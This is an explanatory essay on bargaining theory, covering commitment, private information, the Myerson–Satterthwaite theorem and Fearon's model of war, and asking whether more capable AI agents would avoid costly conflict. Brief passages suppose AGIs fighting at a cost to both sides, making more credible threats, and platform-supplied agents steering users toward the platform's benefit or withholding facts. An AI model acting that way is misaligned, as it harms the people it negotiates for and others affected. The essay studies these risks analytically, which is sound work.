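# Do more capable agents escape bargaining failures? Commitment, conventions and lasting agreements

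## What a bargaining failure is, and what greater ability might change

Bargaining theory studies how parties who could all gain from an agreement choose one, and why they sometimes fail to reach any. Its standard puzzles are strikes, lawsuits whose fees use up the sum in dispute, and wars that leave both countries poorer. How much greater ability would help depends on what goes wrong. If the cause is short-sightedness, anger or bad arithmetic, as is natural to guess, abler parties should suffer fewer of these failures. A toy problem is enough to start telling the possible causes apart.

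### Dividing 100 units

Suppose Anna and Ben can share 100 units of some good if they agree on how to divide them. Each writes down a claim without seeing the other's. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

A payoff, or utility, is a number that represents how much a party values an outcome. For now, each unit of the good is worth one point to either party. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get without a deal, here 0 and 0. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other available outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. Splits of 60 and 40 and of 99 and 1 are both efficient, since efficiency doesn't depend on fairness. Claims of 40 and 40 are inefficient because they waste 20 units. Incompatible demands, meaning firm claims that together exceed 100, waste all 100 units.

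A bargaining failure is an outcome that every party likes less than some other available outcome. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies the same test to "costly conflict" between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems that match people at most tasks). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly broader test. When the parties' aims partly overlap and partly clash, it counts any Pareto-inefficient outcome as conflict, meaning any outcome that could be made better for one party without making it worse for another. This includes wasting something that only one party could have used. The two tests agree when both parties want a good that can be divided finely.

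A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own strategy. If Anna claims 60, Ben's best claim is 40, and if Ben claims 40, Anna's best claim is 60, so that pair is an equilibrium. The same is true of every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100, which makes 101 equilibria in whole units. It is also an equilibrium for both to claim the full 100, because although both get nothing, neither can gain by backing down alone. We therefore can't predict from equilibrium alone which split the parties will reach, or whether they will reach one.

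Theorists usually assume that each party maximises expected utility, which means it weights the payoff of each possible result by how likely it thinks that result is, and picks the action with the highest total. Say Anna thinks Ben is 90 per cent likely to claim 40 and 10 per cent likely to claim 60. Claiming 40 would bring her 40 for certain. Claiming 60 would bring her 60 nine times in ten, or 54 on average, and no other claim does better. So she claims 60. If Ben holds the same view of her, he also claims 60, and they both get nothing.

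Each of them made a sensible choice given their beliefs. Economists would say that the choices were reasonable *ex ante* (judged beforehand) but the outcome was inefficient *ex post* (judged by the result). Bargaining failure is judged ex post, so it doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly.

### A deal that one party may break, and a dispute over which deal to make

Anna and Ben have a mixed-motive problem. They share an interest in agreeing, but they differ over which agreement to reach or are tempted to break the one they make. These two problems call for different remedies, and a classic game illustrates each. The payoffs below come from Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), with Anna's listed first in each cell. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Anna and Ben have a deal and must each decide whether to honour it.

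| Prisoner's Dilemma | Ben keeps the deal | Ben breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Anna breaks it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Anna gains a point by breaking the deal, whatever Ben does. She gets 4 instead of 3 if he keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if he breaks it. The same is true for Ben. The only equilibrium is for both to break the deal and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3 each. They both know what the good agreement is but lack a way to make it binding. A contract that a court would enforce solves the problem completely.

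Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| Chicken | Ben yields | Ben stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anna stands firm** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here breach is not always the better choice, because Anna does best to yield if she expects Ben to stand firm. There are two equilibria in which the parties avoid the crash, one that favours Anna and one that favours Ben, and the parties disagree about which to play. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. With these numbers, standing firm is the better choice for a party who thinks the other more likely than not to yield, so two parties who are both slightly too hopeful will crash. They can also crash when their beliefs are accurate. In a third equilibrium, each party stands firm at random half the time, they average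 2 points each, and one encounter in four ends at zero. Tossing a coin to decide who yields would bring them 2.5 each on average, provided both already accept that the coin decides. No court would have to enforce the result, since the loser of the toss does best to yield once the winner is sure to stand firm.

Baumann describes the difference in terms of two motives, greed (what a party gains by exploiting a cooperator) and fear (what it saves by not being exploited). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, while Chicken has only greed. The Stag Hunt has only fear. Two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but either may settle for a hare because hunting a stag alone yields nothing.

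### Two rules for a fair split

Every full division of the 100 units is efficient, so Anna and Ben cannot use efficiency to choose among them. Bargaining theorists have therefore proposed rules that select a single agreement.

John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. Write *d₁* and *d₂* for the payoffs at the disagreement point and *u₁* and *u₂* for the payoffs under an agreement. The Nash solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains:

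(*u₁* − *d₁*) × (*u₂* − *d₂*)

Nash derived his bargaining solution from four requirements. The result should be efficient, treat parties in identical positions identically, and not depend on the scale used to measure anyone's payoffs. Removing options that the rule would not have chosen should also leave the result unchanged.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the last of these in 1975. They held that the whole range of options matters to a fair result, and required instead that a party whose opportunities improve should never lose by it. Their solution looks at the best payoff each party could hope for in any acceptable agreement, *u₁\** and *u₂\**, and picks the efficient agreement at which

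(*u₁* − *d₁*) / (*u₂* − *d₂*) = (*u₁\** − *d₁*) / (*u₂\** − *d₂*)

In words, each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

In the plain problem both rules recommend 50 and 50. They also agree if Anna has an offer worth 20 elsewhere: she gets 60 and Ben 40, because only the 80 units beyond her fallback are a gain from dealing with each other. (This is why parties work so hard on their disagreement points before they sit down to talk.)

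The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ when the two sides can gain different amounts. Suppose Anna has a small warehouse and can use at most 50 units, while Ben can use all 100, and both again get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution is still 50 units each, because the warehouse rules out only divisions that give Anna more than half, which the Nash solution would not have chosen anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get. Here that fraction is two thirds, so Anna gets 33⅓ units and Ben gets 66⅔.

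Anna and Ben can each cite a respectable principle. If Anna insists on Nash's rule and Ben on Kalai and Smorodinsky's, their claims add up to 116⅔ and they get nothing. Baumann uses the same two rules to make the point that different notions of fairness can prevent a deal even when everyone can see everyone's payoffs. Switching to the rule of maximising the total would not settle their dispute, because every full division that Anna can use has the same total. In other cases, that rule can leave a party with less than it would get by walking away, which is the usual reason for not counting it as a bargaining solution.

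### The claim in dispute

The optimistic view of capable agents starts from the fact that fighting wastes resources. Suppose both sides expect a fight over the 100 units to destroy 20 and leave one side with 50 and the other with 30. Each would get 10 more if they settled on 60 and 40 without fighting. On this view, parties fight only because at least one of them is wrong about how the fight would go, and sufficiently rational agents would correct the error or find a way around it.

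Participants in online discussions of artificial agents have defended the claim in this strong form and offered answers to the obvious objections. They argue that a party with a secret advantage can get something in return for revealing it, because the other side can first promise it a larger share if an inspection confirms the advantage. They also suggest that parties who disagree about who would win could run a small or simulated contest and bind themselves to accept its result.

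Whether rational agents escape bargaining failures depends heavily on what "rational" means. Some defenders of the claim that they do count the power to bind oneself as part of rationality, and hold that an agent which predictably misses gains open to it is not rational. This makes the claim nearly true by definition. The open question is then whether actual agents, as they become better at other things, also become rational in this sense. Sceptics in the same discussions also doubt the workarounds. Merely announcing a secret advantage gives part of it away, and a gap in information bad enough to make two parties fight may also stop them from agreeing on an inspection. The sceptics add that a state is not a single agent, so a faction that gains from a war while others bear the losses may knowingly choose to fight.

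The opposing view is that greater capability is not enough to prevent bargaining failures. Clifton argues that even extremely capable AGIs may sometimes fight at a cost to themselves. Hammond and colleagues write that bargaining failures between parties with hidden information come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not remove them. They expect better communication and better models of one another to eventually remove most failures between agents with identical goals, but they write that agents with partly opposed goals may do worse as they become more able.

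Baumann likewise argues that intelligence does not automatically make agents good at bargaining, and cites humanity's record of wars. This is fairly weak evidence, and the argument from causes is stronger. An optimist can accept the record of wars and reply that software could perhaps let others inspect its mind or rewrite its own motives, which people cannot do.

### Why rational parties fail

Clifton classifies the causes of bargaining failure between expected-utility maximisers, building on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states go to war. The three main causes are private information, inability to commit and miscoordination.

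**Private information** is something relevant to the deal that only one party knows. Suppose Anna and Ben can divide 100 if they agree, and Anna makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Ben has an alternative worth either 10 or 50. He knows which, while Anna thinks 10 is 80 per cent likely. An offer of 51 would satisfy Ben in either case and leave her 49. An offer of 11 would leave her 89 if he accepts, which he will do four times in five, so she would average 71.2. She therefore offers 11. One time in five, Ben takes his alternative of 50 and Anna gets nothing, although 45 for her and 55 for him would have left both better off. More computing power would not change her offer, because 11 already gives her the highest average return.

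Proof would change this. If Ben can show Anna a written offer of 50 from someone else, he will, so if he shows nothing she can conclude that his alternative is worth 10. Economists call this unravelling. Those with the most to show disclose it, and the other side can then infer that anyone who stays silent has less to show. Unravelling fails when giving proof harms the one who gives it. In Clifton's example, a country could demonstrate its military strength only by exposing a secret technology that its rival would then use against it. The remedy is conditional disclosure, for instance only after the rival binds itself not to exploit what it learns. One suggestion for AGIs is that each side hand over a copy of itself, and that the copies inspect one another and report back only what the bargain requires. It is unclear whether anyone could build such a system.

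**Inability to commit** is the problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect its maker to carry out. Without one, the parties may recognize a good agreement but be unable to rely on it. Clifton describes two countries that claim the same holy site and refuse to divide it. A lottery would spare them a war, but the loser has no reason to hand over the site unless something already binds it to the result. The coin toss in Chicken worked without a court because the loser preferred yielding to crashing, but a country that would rather fight than give up the site has no such reason to accept the result. A declining state faces a similar problem if a rising rival cannot credibly promise to treat it gently later.

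**Miscoordination** can remain even when the parties know each other's payoffs and can bind themselves to anything they like. A strong theorem from Kalai and co-authors (2010), which Clifton cites, supports the optimists' view here. It covers parties who have no private information, can randomise together and can make conditional commitments (binding rules whose action depends on what the other party has bound itself to do). Any efficient outcome that gives each of these parties more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. If they can also disclose information conditionally, an efficient equilibrium exists even when they start with private information.

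But parties can fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Anna and Ben had 101 equilibria available and missed them all by each writing 60. If each party must commit before it knows what the other has done, firm and narrow claims can be the best choice for both and still be incompatible. This is the danger in a race to commit first.

Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when drivers follow conflicting rules, using two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Untrained copies failed to clear the road in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, and the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. The experimenters built in the conflict, and the model is now far behind the best, so the figures don't show how often such failures would occur in practice.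 Still, each driver followed a good rule, and both wanted the ambulance to get through. They lacked a shared convention, a regularity that each party follows because it expects the others to. Anna and Ben would also have to agree on whom the convention favours.

Clifton also discusses some minor causes of bargaining failure. An indivisible good can block a deal if the parties have no way to draw lots for it. Parties may also settle into a poor equilibrium when a better one is available, as when both hunters go for hares, though Clifton thinks this unlikely between rational agents. Some preferences also favour conflict. Suppose Ben is spiteful and subtracts half of Anna's payoff from his own. He will then refuse any share below 33⅓, and if Anna feels the same way, only splits between 33⅓ and 66⅔ are acceptable to both. If each minds the other's gain as much as they value their own, no split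 is better for both than no deal, so failing to agree is no longer a bargaining failure.

Clifton argues informally that the full list is complete, apart from implausible edge cases. It covers only single agents who maximise expected utility. People who misjudge their own chances can fail in other ways, as can internally divided governments, and greater ability might well prevent some of those failures.

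### Five things that "capability" can mean

The two sides often talk past each other because "more capable" covers at least five different abilities, and each bears on different causes.

| Ability | Cause it might ease | Where it stops helping, or does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Computing: working out consequences and searching for deals | None of the three directly, though a wider search can turn up better deals | Finds all 101 stable splits and has no reason to prefer one |
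| Predicting others | Private information, in part; miscoordination, if the forecast is right | Rewards an opponent for being stubborn |
| Proving facts about oneself | Private information | Some facts weaken whoever reveals them |
| Binding oneself | Inability to commit | Incompatible demands; more believable threats |
| Enforcing terms | Inability to commit | Needs agreed terms first; the same force can serve extortion |

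*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar list of what cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. Understanding corresponds roughly to prediction, and institutions such as legal systems do much of the enforcing. Raw computation is not listed separately. "Communication" here covers both stating a claim and making it credible, which bargaining theory has to separate. Ben can tell Anna clearly that his alternative is worth 50, and she still has no reason to believe him. Binding also differs from enforcing, because a party that has truly bound itself will keep its commitment with nobody watching, while enforcement relies on someone else's power to punish.

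Being able to predict the other side's claim helps a bargainer less than one might expect. If Ben can foresee with certainty that Anna will claim 90, his best reply is to claim 10. If Anna knows this, she has good reason to become the sort of person who claims 90. When both predict well, each one's forecast depends on the other's, and many pairs of claims are consistent with perfect foresight on both sides.

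The ability to bind oneself has the most uneven effects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a binding promise to keep the deal if the other side does too raises both parties' payoffs from 1 to 3. In Chicken, a party that visibly binds itself to stand firm gets 4, but if both do so simultaneously, they get nothing. Hammond and colleagues call commitment "dual-use" for this kind of reason. Their example is Perimeter, the Soviet system intended to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could no longer order one. It made the threat of retaliation more believable but left little room to call off the retaliation after a mistake.

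A perfect ability to prove claims and make commitments might remove the first two causes in Clifton's list. But agents would acquire these abilities gradually, and Clifton warns that the intermediate stages could be worse than the start. A party whose threats have become somewhat more credible may make more of them, and then have to carry some out. Proof may also have limits if the only way to learn how willing a very complex agent is to fight is to run resource-intensive simulations of it.

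The order in which the abilities arrive also matters. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect a rival or build a successor that the rival could trust. Until then, they might handle the problems of information and commitment little better than people do. Even an agent that knew how to make itself transparent might delay doing so if the work took long enough for a competitor to pull ahead.

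## A buyer and a seller who each hide their price

The best-known argument that bargaining should succeed comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a noisy machine earns a workshop owner 50 a week but disturbs a neighbour's sleep, a harm she values at 80. If the law gives her a right to quiet, the owner can't offer her enough to give it up, and the machine stops. If the law lets the owner make noise, she can pay him between 50 and 80 to stop, and both are better off. The machine stops either way, so the law affects only whether the neighbour has to pay. Other economists drew the Coase theorem from his 1960 article: if bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who holds which rights, the parties reach an efficient result whoever holds the rights at the start.

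In practice bargaining takes time, attention and often lawyers. If these demands are the main obstacle, reducing them should produce more efficient deals. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents (here, software that searches, negotiates and pays on someone's behalf) to reduce them dramatically. An agent could run many negotiations at once, start haggling over a holiday rental more than a year ahead, and bargain over purchases too small to be worth a person's time. The chapter is more cautious than its title, which suggests a point at which negotiating is so easy that bargains of Coase's kind are everywhere. It builds on an older argument of Coase's, from 1937, about why firms exist, and it warns that hidden information can leave markets inefficient however little the agents cost. For instance, a consumer's agent may hold back facts to get a better price.

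Hidden information is a problem for the neighbours too. The neighbour knows that quiet is worth 80 to her, but she doesn't know that the machine earns its owner only 50. He would like her to believe it earns 75. If she offers 60 and he holds out for more, the machine may keep running, even though both would gain from a deal at that price. Free bargaining is therefore not enough for the Coase theorem to hold, and a 1983 result shows how much more is needed.

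### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied about the simplest sale there is. Anna owns one object that can't be divided, and Ben might buy it. Each knows their own valuation, meaning the amount of money the object is worth to them, but can only guess at the other's. The theorem rests on these conditions:

- The two valuations are independent, so Anna learns nothing about Ben's from her own.
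- Each valuation can fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap. Nobody can be sure beforehand that a sale makes sense.
- Both parties are risk-neutral (they care only about their average gain), and a dollar is worth the same to them with or without the object.
- Taking part is voluntary: neither party, knowing their own valuation, expects to lose by it.
- No outsider puts in money.

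Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which Anna sells the object to Ben if and only if he values it more than she does.

"No procedure" includes sealed bids, weeks of haggling and protocols that nobody has invented yet. Myerson and Satterthwaite could cover them all by using the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, we can imagine a mediator who privately asks Anna and Ben for their valuations, works out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carries out the result. If Anna could gain by lying to the mediator, she could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as though her valuation were different, so it would not have been an equilibrium. Anything bargainers can achieve by some procedure, they can therefore also achieve by one in which neither gains by lying. Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to show that no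 procedure of this kind can be efficient.

The difficulty is that getting honest reports costs money. Anna will report truthfully only if she can't improve her price by exaggerating. Under one scheme that achieves this, the mediator sells the object whenever Ben reports the higher valuation, charges Ben the figure Anna reported, and pays Anna the figure Ben reported. If her valuation is 30 and his is 70, he pays 30 and she receives 70. Neither can gain by lying, because each party's own report affects only whether the sale happens. But each of them gains 40, which is all the value the sale created, so the mediator has to cover a shortfall of 40.

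The mediator can't recover the money by charging both parties a fee to take part, because an owner whose valuation is at the top of the range expects to gain nothing from a sale and would refuse to pay any fee. The mediator can't waive the fee for her alone, since every other owner would then claim to be like her. A more complex payment scheme doesn't help either. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) shows that once a procedure fixes which pairs trade, it also fixes how much each party must expect to gain to stay honest, apart from a flat sum.

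Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated the shortfall. If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average to make efficient trade possible. The average gain from efficient trade is also 1/6, so the subsidy would have to be at least as large as the gain.

### An example with two sealed offers

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a procedure that two people could actually use. Anna writes down an asking price and Ben writes down a bid. If his bid is at least as high as her price, he buys the object at the midpoint of the two. If not, she keeps it. Write *s* for the seller's valuation and *b* for the buyer's, and let both fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. In one equilibrium,

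Anna asks ⅔*s* + ¼, and Ben bids ⅔*b* + 1/12.

It is worth checking that Anna can't do better. Ben's bids fall evenly between 1/12 and ¾. Suppose she raises her asking price *a* by a tiny amount. She gains half of the increase whenever Ben's bid is higher than *a*, and the chance of that is proportional to ¾ − *a*. She also loses the sale when his bid is almost exactly *a*, and each such sale would have earned her *a* − *s*. At the best price the gain and the loss balance:

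½(¾ − *a*) = *a* − *s*, which gives *a* = ⅔*s* + ¼.

If she asked for exactly her valuation, *a* − *s* would be zero, so she would lose nothing by missing a sale at that price. She might therefore gain by asking for a little more. Ben has a similar reason to bid a little less than his own valuation.

If Anna's valuation is 0.3, she asks 0.45. If Ben's is 0.6, he bids about 0.48 and they trade. If his is 0.5, he bids about 0.42 and they don't trade, although a price of 0.4 would have left each of them 0.1 better off. In general, they trade only if Ben's valuation exceeds Anna's by at least ¼. The table compares this arrangement with three others, using the same range of valuations.

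| Arrangement | Sale happens when | Chance of a sale | Average total gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both valuations known | *b* is above *s* | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Sealed offers, as above | *b* − *s* is at least ¼ | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Price fixed in advance at ½ | *s* is below ½ and *b* above it | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises own profit | *b* − *s* is at least ½ | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% |

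Anna and Ben reason perfectly in the sealed-offer equilibrium and still lose about 16 per cent of the possible gains from trade. They miss almost half of the worthwhile sales (7 in 16), but these are the sales with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure would do better here. Under any rules, the average gap between the two valuations in completed sales must be at least ½. If every worthwhile sale went through, that average would be only ⅓, so some sales with small gaps have to fail.

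Fixing the price in advance works surprisingly well for such a crude method. Neither side can move the price by misstating their valuation, and the only gains lost are from pairs whose valuations are both above the price or both below it. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that this holds more widely. If the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's valuation, a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gain. The broker in the last row controls access to the deal and sets terms to suit himself, and he does best by blocking all but the most lucrative sales. This matters for AI agents because Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to supply many of them, and such an agent may steer its user towards whatever benefits the platform.

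The 16 per cent loss also depends on the parties being able to walk away from a deal they know to be good. Anyone who knows the formula can work out a party's valuation from their offer. Once Anna and Ben see both offers, there is a 7/32 probability that they will realise they have just missed a profitable sale. They would then want to try again, but if they expected a second round, they would have no reason to make the same offers in the first.

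Unlimited time to talk doesn't solve the problem either. Ausubel and colleagues point out that the theorem also holds for bargaining in many rounds, as long as both parties discount the future at the same rate. In a long negotiation, delay plays the role that refusal plays in a single round. Ben shows that his valuation is low by being willing to wait, and waiting uses up part of the gain. Cheap AI negotiators help less than one might expect, because the limit depends on the waiting time multiplied by the loss from each day of waiting. If that daily loss is halved, a party has to wait twice as long to prove the same thing.

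### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem's conditions are fairly demanding, and efficient trade is possible in several cases where they fail. If everyone knows that Anna's valuation is below 0.4 and Ben's is above 0.6, they can trade at 0.5, and only the price is left to settle. Efficient trade may also be possible when the valuations are correlated. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia drop the assumption that a dollar is always worth the same. They find that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their valuations enough, and argue that realistic levels of risk aversion are sufficient.

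Competition greatly reduces the loss from hidden prices. Ausubel and colleagues report that in markets with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, where a single price balances supply and demand, each trader's exaggeration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, and the total loss in proportion to 1/*m*². If the market is ten times larger, the loss is about a hundredth as large. An agent that can find fifty sellers of the same bicycle may therefore help its owner far more than an agent that haggles expertly with one of them. The neighbour of a noisy workshop can't do this, because she has only one workshop to bargain with.

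Other departures from the theorem's conditions make things worse. So far, each party has known what the object is worth to them. But the seller of a used car often knows something about its quality that would affect its value to the buyer. Suppose a car's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its value to a buyer is 1.5 times as much. Every car should change hands, since the buyer values it more. But at any price *p* up to 1, only owners who value their cars below *p* will sell. Those cars are worth *p*/2 to their owners on average, and therefore ¾*p* to the buyer, which is less than the price. So the buyer refuses at every price, and no cars sell. George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, and later work reviewed by Ausubel and colleagues shows that no other procedure can produce any trade in this example.

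### Evidence from used-car auctions

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) measures how much real bargainers lose, using about 265,000 attempts to sell cars at six American wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were used-car dealers, and the sellers were other dealers or large institutions such as banks and rental companies, so both sides were professionals. Each seller set a secret reserve price before the auction. If the highest bid fell short of it, the auction house relayed offers between the seller and the top bidder, usually by phone, until one side accepted or gave up.

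The main obstacle to a study like this is that nobody can observe what a car is worth to either party. Larsen used the auction prices to estimate buyers' valuations, and sellers' responses to the first offer to learn about theirs. A seller who accepts $6,000 must value the car at no more than that, and a seller who walks away must value it at no less. Across many thousands of cars, these responses put upper and lower limits on the distribution of sellers' valuations. Larsen then compared the actual sales with what fully informed traders would have done, and with the best result that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem allows.

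For cars sold by dealers, traders lost 17 to 23 per cent of the possible gain, or $422 to $1,139 per negotiation. For the institutions' cars, they lost 12 to 20 per cent. About a third of negotiations failed, and in roughly half or more of those, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These figures assume that each trader's valuation reflects their own needs, such as local demand and gaps in their stock. This is plausible for dealers, but the data cannot fully confirm it.

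The similarity to the 16 per cent loss in the sealed-offer example is a coincidence. Larsen estimates that the limit set by the theorem accounts for only $9 to $59 of the loss per negotiation on dealers' cars. Most sellers valued their cars well below what the buyers would pay, so there was usually little doubt that a sale made sense. Nearly all of the loss had other causes. The traders may have settled into a poor equilibrium, or alternating offers may be a wasteful way to haggle. The theoretically best procedure may also be too complicated to run, since traders would need to know the distribution of everyone's valuations and understand why honesty is in their interest. Larsen adds that these problems also stem from hidden information and might disappear without it.

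This partly supports the view that ability helps, because better methods could in principle recover most of the loss. In one simple method, the seller just names a final price, which would bring the total gain close to the theoretical best. But the buyer's average gain would fall from over $800 to between $474 and $649, and an auction house that wants to attract buyers may not want to impose that. Choosing the right partner also matters. Larsen estimates that if sellers bargained with a random bidder rather than the highest one, they and the buyers would lose 39 to 45 per cent of the possible gain.

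The person relaying the offers also affects whether a deal closes. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, examined tens of thousands of phone negotiations in the same trade and found that high-performing mediators were 22 per cent more likely to close a deal than low performers. The high performers did this by helping parties agree faster, rather than by urging those who disagreed to keep going. So some kinds of skill reduce bargaining failures, at least when the skilled person isn't trying to win the negotiation.

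### Which abilities would help

Skill at bidding, by contrast, can leave both sides worse off. Suppose Anna and Ben both write their true valuations in their sealed offers. Every worthwhile sale goes through, and each gains 0.083 on average. If only Anna learns to bid well, her average rises to 0.111, but Ben's falls to 0.037 and their combined gain shrinks. If Ben learns too, they each average 0.070. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gains by learning to exaggerate, even though both would be better off if neither had learned.

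Larsen cites experiments by Valley and colleagues in which people who could talk to each other beat the theoretical limit. Possible reasons include concern for the other person's payoff and a limited ability to pretend to have a different valuation. If people do better because they are less skilled at bargaining, replacing them with more skilful negotiators could make the losses larger.

Verifiable disclosure addresses the cause directly, through the same unravelling as in the case of Ben's written offer. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set out the argument in 1981, and it also works when there are many degrees of quality. Suppose each owner of the used cars that nobody would buy gets a free inspection report, which they may show or keep to themselves. The best car in any group without a shown report is worth more than the group's average, so its owner shows the report. The owner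 of the next-best car then does the same, and so on all the way down, until every car sells.

The argument fails if proof is costly, because an owner whose car is only slightly better than those of the silent owners won't pay to prove it. It also fails if some owners have no proof to give. If one owner in five never had the car inspected, a buyer can't tell whether a silent owner has a bad report or none, so owners of poor cars can pass for owners without a report. Auction houses can avoid both problems by requiring disclosure. Larsen cites such requirements as one reason to think that hidden defects played little part in the wholesale auctions.

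A further problem arises when the other side can use the proof to take the whole gain. Suppose the object is worth nothing to Anna, Ben's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and Anna names a single final price. Her best price is 0.5. If Ben's valuation is 0.4, he walks away. He could prove that it is exactly 0.4, but then she would charge him 0.4 and leave him with nothing, so he has no reason to bother. He does better with a vaguer proof. If he can show only that his valuation is below 0.5, her best price falls to 0.25 and he keeps 0.15. How much a party reveals can therefore matter as much as whether it can reveal anything. (Conditional disclosure would also protect him.)

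Some facts are also hard to prove. An inspector can certify an engine, but not how badly Ben wants the car. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that AI agents could help with sensitive information, because both sides could commit their agents in advance to ask every permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers. A job applicant could then learn about parental leave without revealing an interest in it. This works well for the employer's policy, which exists in writing, but less well for a buyer's highest price. Even if Ben's agent could prove what instructions it had received, Ben could have given it a figure below his real limit.

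## A declining state that faces a rising rival

Two traders can miss a sale they both wanted because they hide their prices, but two governments can fight a war that leaves both worse off even when neither hides anything. They may know each other's armies and aims exactly and agree on who would probably win. War can still break out when one of them is growing stronger and has no way to promise how it will behave once it is strong.

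### Settlements that both sides prefer to war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave a precise form to the argument that both sides could do better by settling than by fighting. His model has two states, A and B, and a good that they can divide, such as territory. A gets a share *x* between 0 and 1, and B gets the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p* and B wins everything with probability 1 − *p*. War costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. It is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, and both prefer a peaceful division whenever

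*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

If A would win a war 70 per cent of the time and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than war. The range is as wide as the two losses added together, so it exists whenever war causes some loss. To explain a war, we therefore need to know why a government couldn't gain more from a settlement, as well as why it expected to gain from fighting.

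The result assumes that neither government likes gambling for its own sake, and that the good can be divided finely. Fearon thinks few disputes are indivisible, because governments can pay each other or trade concessions on other matters. In 1898, for example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

### When the odds change tomorrow

Suppose a declining state and a rising rival both claim a province that yields 1 unit of value today and another tomorrow. The winner of a war today would get both units. The declining state would win that war with probability 0.8, but its chance of winning falls to 0.3 tomorrow. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and both sides know all these numbers.

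War today is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining state and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the rival. They would lose 0.2 between them by fighting, so there are peaceful deals that both prefer to war. For instance, the declining state could take the whole yield today and 0.6 of it tomorrow.

But by tomorrow the rival can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so it won't accept the 0.4 that this deal leaves it. It will concede at most 0.4 to the declining state. Even if the declining state gets everything today, it can't count on more than 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 from peace, so it attacks.

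| | Declining state | Rising rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| A deal that both prefer to war today | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| The best the declining state can count on from peace | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The rival would gladly sign the deal in the middle row, and might sincerely intend to keep it. But it can't commit itself to keeping the deal later, when it will have a better option. Fearon stresses that the distrust comes from the situation and doesn't depend on doubt about the rival's motives. The declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a future attack.

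In Fearon's own version, the game goes on forever and the rising state makes all the demands. Tomorrow it would leave the declining state only the 0.2 that state could get by fighting, so peace would be worth even less to the declining state. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that war can follow even if the rising state concedes as much as it credibly can. The two sides fight if what the rising state could get by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war now. In the example, what the rival could get by fighting grows by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, while avoiding war saves only 0.2.

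Fearon suggests that the declining state could also solve the problem itself, by committing to fight tomorrow if the rival demands too much. In this example, a binding threat could raise the state's share tomorrow from 0.2 to only 0.4, because the rival would rather fight than give more. That isn't enough to prevent an attack today. The threat would work if war were more destructive. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, attacking today would be worth 1.4 to the declining state, and peace up to 1.5.

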